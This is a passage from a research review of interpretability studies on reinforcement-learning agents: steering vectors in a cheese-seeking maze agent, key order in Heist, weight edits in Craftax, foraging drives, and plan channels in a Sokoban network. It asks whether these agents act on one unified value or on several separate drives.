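The two asymmetries puzzled Turner, but they may have a common explanation. The cheese vector represents something already visible in the maze, so subtracting it removes that signal, while adding it only repeats information the network already has. The corner vector represents an open path that is usually absent from the maze where the researchers apply it, so adding it supplies a new signal, while subtracting it removes nothing. If so, each vector acts more as a signal that something is present than as a measure of how much the agent wants it. The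 graded effect of the corner vector in one maze fits this explanation less well. The asymmetry also isn't universal, since adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in one maze that Turner tried with the n = 6 network.

The way the vectors transfer between mazes also suggests that they carry cues about place. A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. A general desire for cheese should not depend on where the cheese is. In some mazes, subtracting the vector had exactly the same effect on behavior as hiding the cheese, though in at least one maze it did not.

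The corner vector often transfers between mazes, but Turner found that when the vector came from a small maze, the agent in a larger maze went to the middle. Small mazes have padding around them in the picture, so their top-right corner is not in the corner of the picture. The vector may therefore carry a location as well as a general attraction to corners.

Finally, the team subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner, so the two edits did not interfere with each other. We would expect this from two separate drives, but an agent with a single evaluator would do the same, since one edit removes an option from the evaluator's inputs and the other makes a different option more prominent.

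### Several drives or one evaluator

Mini and colleagues' interpretation draws heavily on shard theory, the hypothesis that reinforcement learning builds up separate influences on an agent's behavior, called shards. In this theory, each shard activates in situations like those where it earlier led to reward. The shards compete or cooperate to produce the agent's choices, and the strength of each depends on context. In the maze, one shard would favor the cheese and another the top-right corner.

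The choice statistics fit this account well. During training, the cheese was always near the corner, and the mouse was usually already close when it made its final choice between the two. In testing, the agent pursued the cheese most reliably when the cheese was near both the mouse and the corner, the conditions under which the agent had been rewarded in training.

Supporters also point out that training left the network with a tendency to move toward the top-right corner, even though this was not a successful strategy. The cheese could be anywhere in a 5 × 5 region, so an agent that went to the corner square would usually miss it. They take this as evidence against the idea that training selects one goal that maximizes reward. But a slightly longer rule, "go to the top-right region, then go to the cheese", would have earned full reward. An agent with that rule would also appear to have two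 competing goals once the cheese was placed elsewhere.

Shard theory can also fit most patterns of choice after the fact if the strength of each influence can depend on any feature of the maze. The team formed its main impressions from videos before running the statistics, but the theory alone did not specify which distances would matter or by how much.

### Belief or motivation

Critics objected that the cheese-tracking channels might only encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change this belief but could leave the agent's desires the same. If so, editing channel 55 would mislead the agent about the cheese's location without affecting how much it wants cheese.

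In one reply, which was partly about terminology, members of the team said that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant whatever part of the network's computation draws the agent to a location that depends on where the cheese is. They argued that any motivation is ultimately made of parts that don't look like motivations on their own, so a signal for the cheese's location can be part of one. But they agreed that editing beliefs would not reliably control a much more capable agent, because its plans would depend on its beliefs about the world in complicated ways.

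The second, empirical reply was that different channels seemed to start computations that each favor cheese under slightly different conditions. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affected behavior only in certain parts of the maze. If all 11 channels were copies of one belief, we might expect editing any of them to have the same effect. The difference is suggestive, but redundant estimates of position can also vary in quality from place to place, and the team did not trace how later layers use each channel.

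The first reply is reasonable if the aim is to find where an agent's target is stored. It doesn't settle whether the agent has one value or several drives, because a movable target is compatible with both. For example, both imaginary agents from the previous section go to the corner when the cheese is 8 steps away. If researchers edit the location signal so that the cheese seems to be only 2 steps away, the single-value agent's evaluator stays the same but now rates the false location at 6.4, against 3 for the corner, so the agent walks to the false location.

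The two-drive agent also walks to the false location, because the edit raises its cheese drive from 0 to 7.5, well above its corner drive. If the researchers instead place the target 8 steps away, both agents ignore it and head for the corner. Both would therefore reproduce the real agent's pattern, in which edits often work but tend to fail for distant targets.

An edit that changed how much the agent values cheese would be more informative than one that changed where the agent locates it. Raising that value would make the agent travel farther for cheese in every part of the maze, but it would still look for the cheese in the same place. Researchers could then complete the mediation test by making an equal edit to the value of the corner. No published edit changes only the value of cheese. The cheese vector comes closest, but its effect depends on position, which suggests that it mostly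 hides the cheese from the agent.

The maze is also a limited test of whether the agent values options on a common scale. It offers only two options, so it can't be used to test for preference cycles, which need at least three. Training never varied the amount of cheese, so there is no natural way to improve one option slightly and see whether that breaks a near-tie. The network also has a value head, but its predictions need separate tests.

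### Would broader training remove the pattern?

Critics also argued that the agent's behavior reflects its narrow training, and that it would simply have learned to find cheese if the cheese had appeared in many parts of the maze. Some predicted that a stronger agent would look much more like a maximizer of one reward. They thought the mixture of goals appears only because this agent fails so often in the new mazes.

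The team replied that the network was not weak. It had learned to reach the cheese in nearly every training episode, and a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer had learned the task too. A team member also retrained networks with the same design and saw similar behavior.

The other 14 networks provide a more direct test. Before checking them, Turner gave an 80% probability that the cheese vector would clearly work in at least seven. It worked in nearly all of them, which Turner judged by looking at the agents' action probabilities in sample mazes. The n = 1 network never went out of its way for cheese, because the cheese had always been in the same square during training, so the vector had nothing to suppress. The n = 2 network rarely pursued cheese, so its result was ambiguous. The effect was also less clean in the n = 14 network. Even the n = 15 network, trained with cheese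 across much of the maze, sometimes went toward the corner.

These results show that the cheese vector isn't specific to one network. They are weaker evidence that the conflict between cheese and corner would persist under broad training. Langosco and colleagues found that agents reached the cheese more often in fully random mazes as the training region grew, although they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. In the coin game, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization.

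Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why the share of such levels matters. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and going to the corner fails in only 1% of training mazes. An agent that always went to the corner would then lose at most 0.01 in average return. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average return, the agent may never correct the mistake.

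They tested this in similar mazes where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. Agents given standard training kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the mazes. They then tried methods that choose training mazes by regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the return the agent gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods train it on more of those mazes. Agents trained this way learned to find the cheese when it was elsewhere in only 1% of the original mazes.

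The critics are therefore probably right that better training would remove much of the visible conflict. But an agent that always reaches the cheese could still have more than one evaluator, such as a corner drive that a stronger cheese drive nearly always outweighs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured behavior and did not look for a leftover corner drive inside their agents. This evidence also leaves the prediction about stronger agents open, because the 15 maze networks share one design and none of them learns a model of its environment to plan.

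### Preferences among many objects

A later experiment suggests that some agents' choices follow a common ranking, even when training gave them no reason to rank anything. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular shape and color in small mazes. Some agents learned only one target, and others were then retrained on a second. The researchers tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with one pair in each maze and 100 runs per pair.

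They gave each object one score per agent and modeled the probability of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, this model predicts that it will choose A over C 88% of the time. Each object has the same score in every pair, so the scores would predict badly if the agent preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest, rotating which quarter they held out. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, averaged across 108 agents, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often.

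This is more demanding than finding some reward function that fits the behavior, which is always possible. The cheese-and-corner maze cannot test this kind of consistency. But each result averages over 100 mazes with different layouts, so the effects of distance that Mini and colleagues found would largely cancel out. An agent could rank objects consistently on average even if its choice in any particular maze depended on the layout. The accuracy also measures only whether the prediction identified the object that won more often, not whether the predicted probability was right.

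The scores seem to come from several attractions that the agents learned at different times during training. After retraining on a second target, agents kept pursuing features of the first, even when the second did not share them. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned to value the second target's other feature less than they otherwise would have. Shape generally influenced choices more than color, but Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in one of their mazes, where an agent trained on a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature dominates therefore appears to depend on the objects or the network.

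An agent that sums a fixed attraction to shape and a fixed attraction to color could produce a consistent ranking, because a weighted sum is a single score. Brown and Young's results are compatible with such a sum, but because they come from choices alone, they do not show whether the network computes the total before it picks a direction.

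## Agents trained with several targets or competing needs

Brown and Young trained maze agents on one or two targets, and the agents chose as if each object had its own score. Each score was close to the sum of an attraction to the object's color and an attraction to its shape. Brown and Young described each agent's choices both with a separate score for each of the 24 objects and with sums of scores for the ten colors and shapes. The mismatch between predicted and observed outcomes, measured by KL divergence, was 0.368 for uniform guessing, 0.125 for the sums and 0.092 for the separate scores. The sums therefore achieved 88% of the separate scores' improvement over guessing.

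Brown and Young also modeled how training builds these attractions. In a simplified version, training on a target raises the scores of its color and its shape equally until they add up to a fixed level, say 1.4. An agent trained to find a red cross ends up with 0.7 for red and 0.7 for crosses. If it then retrains on a black cross, crosses already score 0.7, so training adds only 0.35 to black and 0.35 to crosses. Red stays at 0.7. The agent then scores a black cross at 1.4 and a red cross at 1.75, so it prefers its old target to its new one. When they fitted a version of the full model that ignored the first target, the mismatch rose from 0.151 to 0.204.

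Other researchers have looked inside agents that pursue several things within a single environment.

### Three keys and a gem

*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* summarizes a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town on an agent that plays Heist, a maze game. In the hardest levels, the agent must collect blue, green and red keys in that order to open three matching locked doors and reach a gem. The researcher trained a small network with five convolutional layers on an unlimited supply of mazes for about 800 million steps, and the network mastered the game.

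The researcher then removed the locks. The keys no longer had any use, so an agent that maximized discounted return would have gone straight to the gem. The trained agent still strongly favored the order blue, green, red, gem. In a cross-shaped maze with a different object in each arm, it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

To see how the network represents the objects, the researcher had the agent walk toward a single object in a T-shaped maze. At every step, the researcher recorded the activations once with each of four objects (the blue key, green key, red key and gem) in the same place, and averaged each channel over the whole map. No channels stood out as specific to one object, unlike the cheese channels of the earlier maze agent. The same channels responded to all four objects at different levels, and their averages rose and fell together along the route. The correlation between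 objects averaged 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, two of the later convolutional layers.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The four pictures were identical except for one object, so the averages would probably have moved together even if the network treated the objects differently. The constant gaps between the objects are more interesting, but a channel that responds more to blue than to green could also produce them. An object that the agent never had reason to collect would be a useful control.

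### Shifting a whole layer

The researcher next added the same number to every activation in a layer while the agent was in the cross-shaped maze. With +4.8 in conv4a, the agent took the green key first 94% of the time. With −5.8, it took the red key first 52% of the time, the highest rate for red in that layer. The agent could still find its way around, although at the extremes it more often failed to collect anything. Smaller shifts were enough in an earlier layer, conv2a, where +0.30 sent the agent to the red key 75% of the time. It was hard to make the agent choose the gem except in the first layer, where the best shift worked 50% of the time.

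A simple map of values would not behave this way. If the activation at each place represented the value of going there, adding 4.8 everywhere would raise the values of all four arms equally and leave their order unchanged. Later layers may distort a constant shift, but the addition seems to have changed something other than the arms' relative values.

In some channels, activations are strongly negative over the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around it jump to near zero. The researcher calls this spatial gating. During one episode, the average activation in one conv4a channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8. A shift of +4.8 is about 40% of that rise, so it may make an early scene resemble a later one in which the blue key is already gone.

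This explains the switch to green but not the switch to red. Red is the last key in the sequence, yet the agent chose it when the researcher shifted conv4a in the negative direction or conv2a in the positive direction. The researcher suggests that the signal may somehow wrap around, but is unsure.

A more direct test set the activations to zero in three arms of the maze. The agent could still walk anywhere, but in 100% of tests it went to the unedited arm, whichever objects the other arms held. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough, and leaving out one of these lowered the success rate by up to 25%. This result is more convincing than the shifts because zero is a normal value for these channels. The study describes the negative activations both as marking places to visit and as suppressing future targets. The result fits the first description better, because removing activations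 that suppressed targets should have attracted the agent to the edited arms, and it avoided them.

### What the probes found

The researcher also trained linear probes on each layer to decode which object was the current target and which direction the agent should move.

| Layer | Accuracy for direction | Accuracy for current target |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 25% | 20% |
| conv2a | 43% | 97% |
| conv3a | 64% | 99% |
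| conv4a | 52% | 98% |
| fc1 | 63% | 88% |
| fc2 | 67% | 77% |
| fc3 | 21% | 20% |

The study interprets this as two phases, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers (fc1 to fc3) turn it into movement. That is plausible, but the probe scores for the current target may not show that the network represents it as a target. Because the order is fixed, the keys still in the maze reveal which target comes next, so a probe could score 99% just by detecting keys.

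The linear probe's score of 20% on conv1a is also odd, because five single channels in that layer each detect the blue key with over 90% accuracy, and five others detect the red key. A probe on the whole layer could use those channels and ignore the rest, so the low score may mean that the probe was poorly fitted rather than that the information was missing.

Finally, the researcher used sparse autoencoders to check whether the shared channels mixed separate signals for each object, which the autoencoders should have been able to separate. The researcher trained five on each of conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many patterns as the layer had channels. The agent performed nearly as well on the rebuilt activations, but single patterns still steered it toward several different objects. This supports the view that the objects share a code, provided the autoencoders were sparse enough. With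 only a weak penalty on using many patterns at once, an autoencoder can rebuild a layer almost perfectly by copying its channels.

### A scale of value or a stage in a sequence

If all the objects share a magnitude, it could be a common scale of value, where each object's level reflects how much the agent wants it. One experiment seems to support this: when the researcher set single channels to chosen values at one location, different ranges of values made the agent move toward different objects. But most of these values lay beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, so the agent may never use such a scale in ordinary play.

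Alternatively, the magnitude may track how much of the fixed sequence remains. This is easy to confuse with value, which also rises as the agent gets closer to the gem. Suppose the gem is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent picks up a key with 40 steps left. Its value is 6.62 one step before, 6.69 at the key and 6.76 one step after. Picking up the key adds no more than any other step, because a competent agent's value already accounts for getting it. The activations in the Heist network jump exactly when the agent picks up a key, which fits a record of how much of the sequence remains better than an estimate of return.

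The agent's tendency to keep to the order in mazes without locks suggests the same thing. But Heist can't settle the question, because it never trains the agent to trade one good against another. Testing whether the agent values goods on a common scale would require objects that it could reasonably take in any order, with varying rewards.

All these results come from one game and one reduced network, mostly from a single point in its training. The researcher also found spatial gating at other points, but the roles of individual channels changed.

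### Moving goals by moving weights

*Searching for Goals* tried to retarget an agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent earns rewards for many achievements, such as gathering materials, making tools and killing monsters. It is a transformer with about 5 million parameters that processes a buffer of past observations.

The researcher first trained linear probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but probes trained on the raw observation did about as well. In Craftax, what the agent sees and carries often makes the next sensible step obvious. Steering with the probes' directions also failed to make the agent pursue other goals. A raw-observation baseline would have been useful for the Heist probes too, since the objects in view also reveal the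 target there.

Editing the weights worked much better. The researcher took these steps:

1. Train a copy of the agent for 50 million more steps with a new reward, such as one for killing cows and nothing else, while penalizing changes to the weights.
2. Rank the weights by how much they changed.
3. Copy only the most-changed weights into the original agent.

Copying 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, from the retrained agent into the original made the original do equally well at the new task. When the researcher copied the weights for two tasks at once, averaging any that overlapped, the agent for the most part pursued both.

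This looks a lot like a set of drives that training can strengthen separately. The researcher similarly suggests that copying the weights for gathering coal may just strengthen the agent's existing heuristics for gathering it. On this view, the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals rather than a general planner that could work toward any goal it was given.

However, the experiment doesn't rule out a single evaluation. If a network scored each option by adding a term for cows to a term for coal, training could still raise each term separately. The penalty on changing weights also encourages small, compact edits, so the copied weights may show how small an edit can add a behavior, but not how the original agent made its choices. A sharper test would be to place the agent between a cow and some coal, copy in increasing amounts of the cow edit, and check whether its choices shift smoothly.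 The negative probe result is also limited, because the probes tested for upcoming events and not for a value.

### Food, water, sleep and predators

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, modified Craftax into a foraging game in which the agent has to balance several needs. It eats cows, drinks from lakes, sleeps to recover energy and avoids predators in an arena of 96 × 96 squares, of which it sees only 9 × 11 at a time. The reward at each step is

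0.1 × [1 + s(health) + s(food) + s(drink) + s(energy)]

where s is +1 if the level is above 5, −1 if it is below 5, and 0 if it is exactly 5. An agent with all four levels above 5 earns 0.5 per step. It earns 0.3 if one falls short, 0.1 if two do and −0.1 if three do. (The paper describes the reward as positive only when all four are above the threshold, but the formula is more lenient.) Every shortfall costs 0.2, so the reward sets an exchange rate between the needs. The agent also has to stay alive to keep earning, and starvation and severe thirst reduce its health.

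The agents had a recurrent network of 512 units, which carried information from one step to the next. They explored each new arena in widening loops, then returned to food patches they had found. They ate about once every 95 steps, drank about once every 29, and slept around 26% of the time.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 7,978 choices by five agents to find out what drew the agents back to a patch. Agents most strongly favored patches they had visited more recently (a coefficient of 0.598 in magnitude) and patches where they had seen more cows (0.531). They also avoided patches where they had met more predators, but much more weakly (−0.093). Nearness to water made no detectable difference.

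The ratio of two coefficients is a kind of exchange rate. In the regression's units, one unit of cows offsets 5.7 units of predator encounters. But such a rate is built into the regression, which adds weighted features into one score before predicting a choice. It would produce exchange rates even for an agent with separate drives.

It also gives little evidence about trade-offs between needs. Each choice in the data comes from 50 steps before the agent ate, so the regression covers trips that ended in food and leaves out decisions to drink or sleep instead. Its variables describe the history of each patch, not how hungry or thirsty the agent was. An agent with a unified value should accept more danger for food as it gets closer to starving, and more danger for water as it gets closer to dying of thirst. Adding the agent's current food and water levels to the regression would test this.

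A second analysis, by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, did include the agent's condition. They sorted its movements into short-range, mid-range and long-range modes, and found that food level, nearby predators and uncertainty about its own position helped predict switches between them. The mid-range mode often coincided with predators and the short-range mode with eating. These modes could come from separate hunger and fear drives that control the agent at different times, or from a single evaluation, since the best action changes when a predator appears.

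The analysis of the network's internals focused on position. Linear decoders could predict where the agent was relative to its starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future, but only in agents with an extra training objective that rewarded them for predicting their position. Without that objective, decoding was no better than chance. Researchers could look for value in the same way, by training a decoder to predict return on trips for food and then testing it on trips for water.

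### Agents built from separate modules

Some researchers build separate drives into an agent from the start, as Dulberg and colleagues did in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023). Their modular agent had a module for each need, and the modules competed for control of its actions. A standard agent instead learns one value that measures how well it balances all its needs. In simulations, the modular agents were much better than the standard agents at keeping a set of internal variables stable. The researchers argue that a single overall value is hard to learn when an agent has many needs and its world keeps changing.

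Separate modules can also reduce the computation needed for learning. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, which uses modules to model how people act, points out that the computation required by standard reinforcement learning grows exponentially with the number of things an agent has to track. If three objects can each be in any of 100 places, a single value function has to cover a million combinations, while three modules that each track one object have to cover only 300 cases in total.

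In a modular agent, the drives are known, so a researcher can remove the water module and leave the food module's estimates unchanged. Whether the whole agent has a unified value still depends on how the modules settle their competition. Suppose a food module and a water module rate three places:

| Place | Food module | Water module | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lake | 0 | 9 | 9 |
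| Riverbank | 6 | 6 | 12 |

If the agent adds the ratings, it always prefers the riverbank, and its separate drives amount to a unified value.

Now suppose the module with the largest gap between its best and worst available options controls the agent. With all three places available, the gap is 10 for the food module and 9 for the water module, so the agent goes to the pasture. Removing the lake changes the agent's choice to the riverbank, even though it wasn't going to choose the lake, because the gap falls to 4 for the food module and 6 for the water module.

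An agent that gives each place a fixed score can't do this. Researchers could run the same test on a trained forager by offering it three patches and then blocking the one it chooses least. They would need to keep its hunger, thirst and distance from each patch the same.

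## Reading the plans and weights of a Sokoban agent

Researchers have traced many of the weights in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Their account has gaps, but it follows the agent's choices from the picture of the board to the final move, so it gives a good idea of where a single value would have to be.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse and onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level impossible to finish. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 × 8 squares. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for each step, so ten extra steps cancel out the reward for one box. An agent whose single value matched this reward would rate every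 plan by the boxes it places and the steps it takes.

### A network that learned to plan

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It is recurrent, and the activations it carries from one step to the next are its hidden state. The version in the later studies has three convolutional layers and runs through all three three times before every move. Each pass is called a "tick". Each layer has 32 channels laid out over the board, for a total of 96. A small ordinary network then turns the last layer's activations into move probabilities and a value estimate. The DRC was trained with a model-free actor-critic method and was given neither a model of the game nor a search procedure.

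Guez and colleagues defined planning by behavior. They expected a planner to cope with new levels, learn from limited data and do better with more time to compute. The DRC solved 99% of the ordinary test levels, and its success rate fell by only 3.5% when they gave it seven boxes instead of four. When they held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels, so that it processed the same picture repeatedly, it solved about 5% more of them.

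Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a new copy of the network and released it for others to study. They used the penalty of 0.1 per step given above, whereas Guez and colleagues report 0.01. The discount factor was 0.97.

Early in a level, the agent often walks in circles without touching a box. The plan inside the network improves faster during these circles than at other times, even though each step carries a penalty of 0.1. When the researchers gave the agent six thinking steps without penalty, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also retrained the network with an option to stand still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller they made this penalty, the more often the agent stood still, while the total time it spent waiting hardly changed.

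An agent that circles, giving up a little reward for a better chance of success, might be weighing the two on a single scale. But training could also have produced a habit of circling whenever the plan is unfinished. A probe for whether the agent was currently circling scored only 31% on F1, which balances misses against false alarms. Always predicting "yes" scored 13%. The network therefore doesn't seem to clearly represent that it is waiting, let alone how much reward it loses by waiting.

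### Plans that a probe can read

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC agent and looked for plans inside it. They guessed that the agent would keep two pieces of information about each square of the board:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does

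Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after each game had ended. They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the network's activations at each square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw picture, whereas in Craftax the raw observation was enough. The comparison favors the network's probes a little, because a probe that sees only one square of the picture, or a 3 × 3 patch, has very little information. Adding the activations of neighboring squares hardly improved the network's probes, so the network seems to store its plan for each square at the matching position in its own grid.

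The decoded directions usually join into routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes form over the first few ticks through bidirectional search. Several grew at once, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, until the two ends met.

The network also revised its plans. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor to a nearby target. The box would have blocked the corridor, leaving the agent unable to get behind it for the next push. Within a few ticks, the network switched to a longer route that worked. In other levels, it planned to push two boxes to the same target and then reassigned one of them.

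Specially built levels tested how far ahead the agent plans. In these levels, the obvious first push puts a box on a target but seals off a corridor that has another box and target at its far end. The agent solved at least half of the levels with no extra thinking time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three thinking steps to do as well when it was 14 squares long. This is what we would expect if the information that the push is a mistake has to spread along the corridor square by square.

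Bush and colleagues interpret the revisions as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. The network does drop routes that cannot work, but it could do so without scoring them. A rule that deleted blocked routes and extended the others would produce the same revisions.

To edit the plans, they then built levels with a short route and a long one, and checked that the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations at each square of the short route, and the pattern for the direction that led along the long route at its start. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.

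| Edited layer | Agent takes the long path | Agent pushes a box the long way |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| Second | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| Third | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| Third, with random patterns | 27.8% | 4.1% |

The random patterns sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely, but the probes' patterns were much more reliable. The plan therefore influences what the agent does.

These edits do not show why the agent normally prefers the short route, because marking its squares "never" removes the route as an option instead of lowering a rating of it. Subtracting the cheese vector similarly hid the cheese from the maze agent. The 2024 replication suggests that the preference lies elsewhere. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed that instead. They also looked for a value attached to each plan and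 found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

### Channels that hold the route

In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the replication team (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state without probes and found that most had a recognizable function. They call 59 of them path channels. For example, high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

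| Channels | Number | What they mark | Success of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Direction of a future push | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | Direction of a future step | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | Several directions at once | Not reported |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 4 | The coming move | 98.9% |
| Next move, across the board | 4 | The coming move | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | Targets, and some boxes or the agent | Not reported |
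| Unlabeled | 21 | No clear pattern | Not reported |

The last column comes from 10,000 moves in which the researchers edited a group of channels to change what the agent was about to do. The near-perfect scores for the next-move channels are expected because these channels sit just before the output. The score for box movement is more informative because these channels carry the plan itself. It is also slightly higher than the 82.5% that the 2024 study achieved with a probe for the same information. The agent-movement channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was.

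The researchers also tested whether the network relies on path channels to remember its plan. At every step, they erased what the channels had carried over and let the network recompute them from the current picture. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To account for the difference in group size, the researchers repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

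Short-term path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term ones cover moves 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the network store two plans for one square. If one box has to move right across a square and another has to move down across it later, a long-term channel stores the later push until the first box has passed. The activation then moves to a short-term channel.

### How the network builds and prunes a route

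Because each path channel has a plain meaning, the weights between channels are also readable. These weights form kernels, 3 × 3 grids of numbers that the network applies at every square of the board. A kernel can make the activation at one square depend on the activations of its neighbors. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a procedure with these steps:

1. The first layers detect boxes, targets and the agent, and switch on path channels in the squares next to them. This creates short stubs of route.
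2. Plan-extension kernels lengthen each stub by one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Kernels that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn a corner, so a route turns mainly when it cannot go on.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative activation, which stops a route from growing through them.
4. If a route has run into a dead end, the same kernels carry the negative activation back along it. The route fades, and another one can grow from an earlier junction.
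5. Where short-term channels for different directions are active on the same square, each one strengthens itself and suppresses the others. This is a winner-takes-all competition, and normally only one direction survives.
6. The box routes then shape a route for the agent, which has to stand behind each box to push it. Separate channels pick out the first move of that route and pass it to the output.

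The kernels in the second step contain part of a model of the game. To extend a route to the right, a kernel has to place activation where a box would end up after a push in that direction. The network learned this although it was never trained to predict the next state of the board.

Two experiments support the pruning step. In one large level, a route growing back from the target hit a wall and faded, and a route that worked replaced it. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the first route no longer faded and the network planned straight through the wall. They repeated the edit on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activation. Making the activation positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The lower figure may reflect the winner-takes-all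 competition, which also creates negative activations in the short-term channels.

To test the competition, the researchers built a level with two equally good routes, one going down then right and the other right then down. Both routes first appeared with similar strength, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When they set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

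The researchers also examined four more networks trained from different random starting weights, labeling channels automatically by checking how well each one predicted future moves. All four had path channels for the near and distant future and plan-extension kernels. They also showed a winner-takes-all pattern, though the summary of the weights describes that pattern as holding in "most" networks. This makes it unlikely that the procedure is a quirk of one training run.

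### Activation that ignores the cost of steps

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path activations to a Q-function, and the two are similar. Each path activation corresponds to a particular push from a particular square. Targets supply positive activation and obstacles negative activation, and both spread along the route, much as reward spreads backward when an algorithm computes values. Where routes conflict, the higher activation generally wins.

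But the activations don't reflect the 0.1 penalty for each step. Suppose one box is left, and the agent can finish in either 6 steps or 10. Both routes earn 1 for the box and 10 for the level. Without discounting, the short route returns 11 − 0.6 = 10.4 and the long route returns 11 − 1.0 = 10.0. The training discount factor of 0.97 makes the difference larger, with returns of 8.89 and 7.49. A Q-function would assign a higher value to the first push of the short route. Taufeeque and colleagues report no matching difference in the path channels, whose activations do not track the length of a plan.

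The agent usually takes the short route anyway, because the short route connects first. As a rough example, if the routes are 6 and 10 squares long and each end grows by one square per round, the halves of the short route meet after 3 rounds and those of the long route after 5. The short route therefore has two rounds to grow stronger and suppress the long one before the long one is complete.

Breadth-first search, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a maze, uses the same fact. It spreads out from the start one square at a time and stops when it reaches the exit. The first path it finds is a shortest one, so it never has to compare the lengths of finished paths.

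If timing decides between routes, giving a longer route a head start should make the agent prefer it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. They started the network with both routes already drawn in its hidden state, except for the last two squares of each. The network completed both, but the longer route arrived with a higher activation, which the researchers attribute to the stronger straight-line kernels. The network then kept the longer route and deleted the shorter one. When they left three squares of the long route to draw and two of the short one, the network chose the short route.

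If each square takes one step, the agent chose a route with a return of 9.7 over one with a return of 10.3. An agent that compared returns would not do this if it had considered both routes and estimated their returns correctly.

The researchers planted a false history in the network, and false numbers planted in a genuine value calculation would also mislead it at first. But a genuine calculation would keep subtracting the penalty for each step as it updated, so the shorter route would eventually come out ahead. This network instead deleted the shorter route. The experiment used a single level with an artificial starting state, so it is better evidence of what the mechanism can do than of how often it matters.

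Bush and colleagues saw something similar in their agent without inserting anything into its hidden state. They removed a wall partway through a level, which opened a shorter route for one of the boxes. The plan switched to the new route in three of their five published examples and stayed on the old one in the other two. They suggest that the agent treats some routes as complete and stops searching. A winner-takes-all competition would have that effect, because an established route suppresses any new one, even if it is shorter. They did not trace the weights, so this explanation is a guess.

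One result resembles discounting. On boards much larger than those in training, activation fades along a route, which would favor short routes, and the original network cannot extend a plan beyond about 10 to 15 squares. However, the fading seems to come from kernels that are only strong enough for small boards. When the researchers strengthened the recurrent kernels by 20%, the network solved one level on a 40 × 40 board. The 13-square route also arrived with the higher activation despite the fading.

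### Where the critic may get its number

The network estimates return in one place, its value head. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict the value head's output from the hidden state. A probe that saw the whole board explained 97.7 to 99.7% of the variation, depending on the layer. Probes that saw one square at a time explained only 41.0 to 79.2%, and the researchers could not find a pattern suggesting that these probes were detecting the values of different plans.

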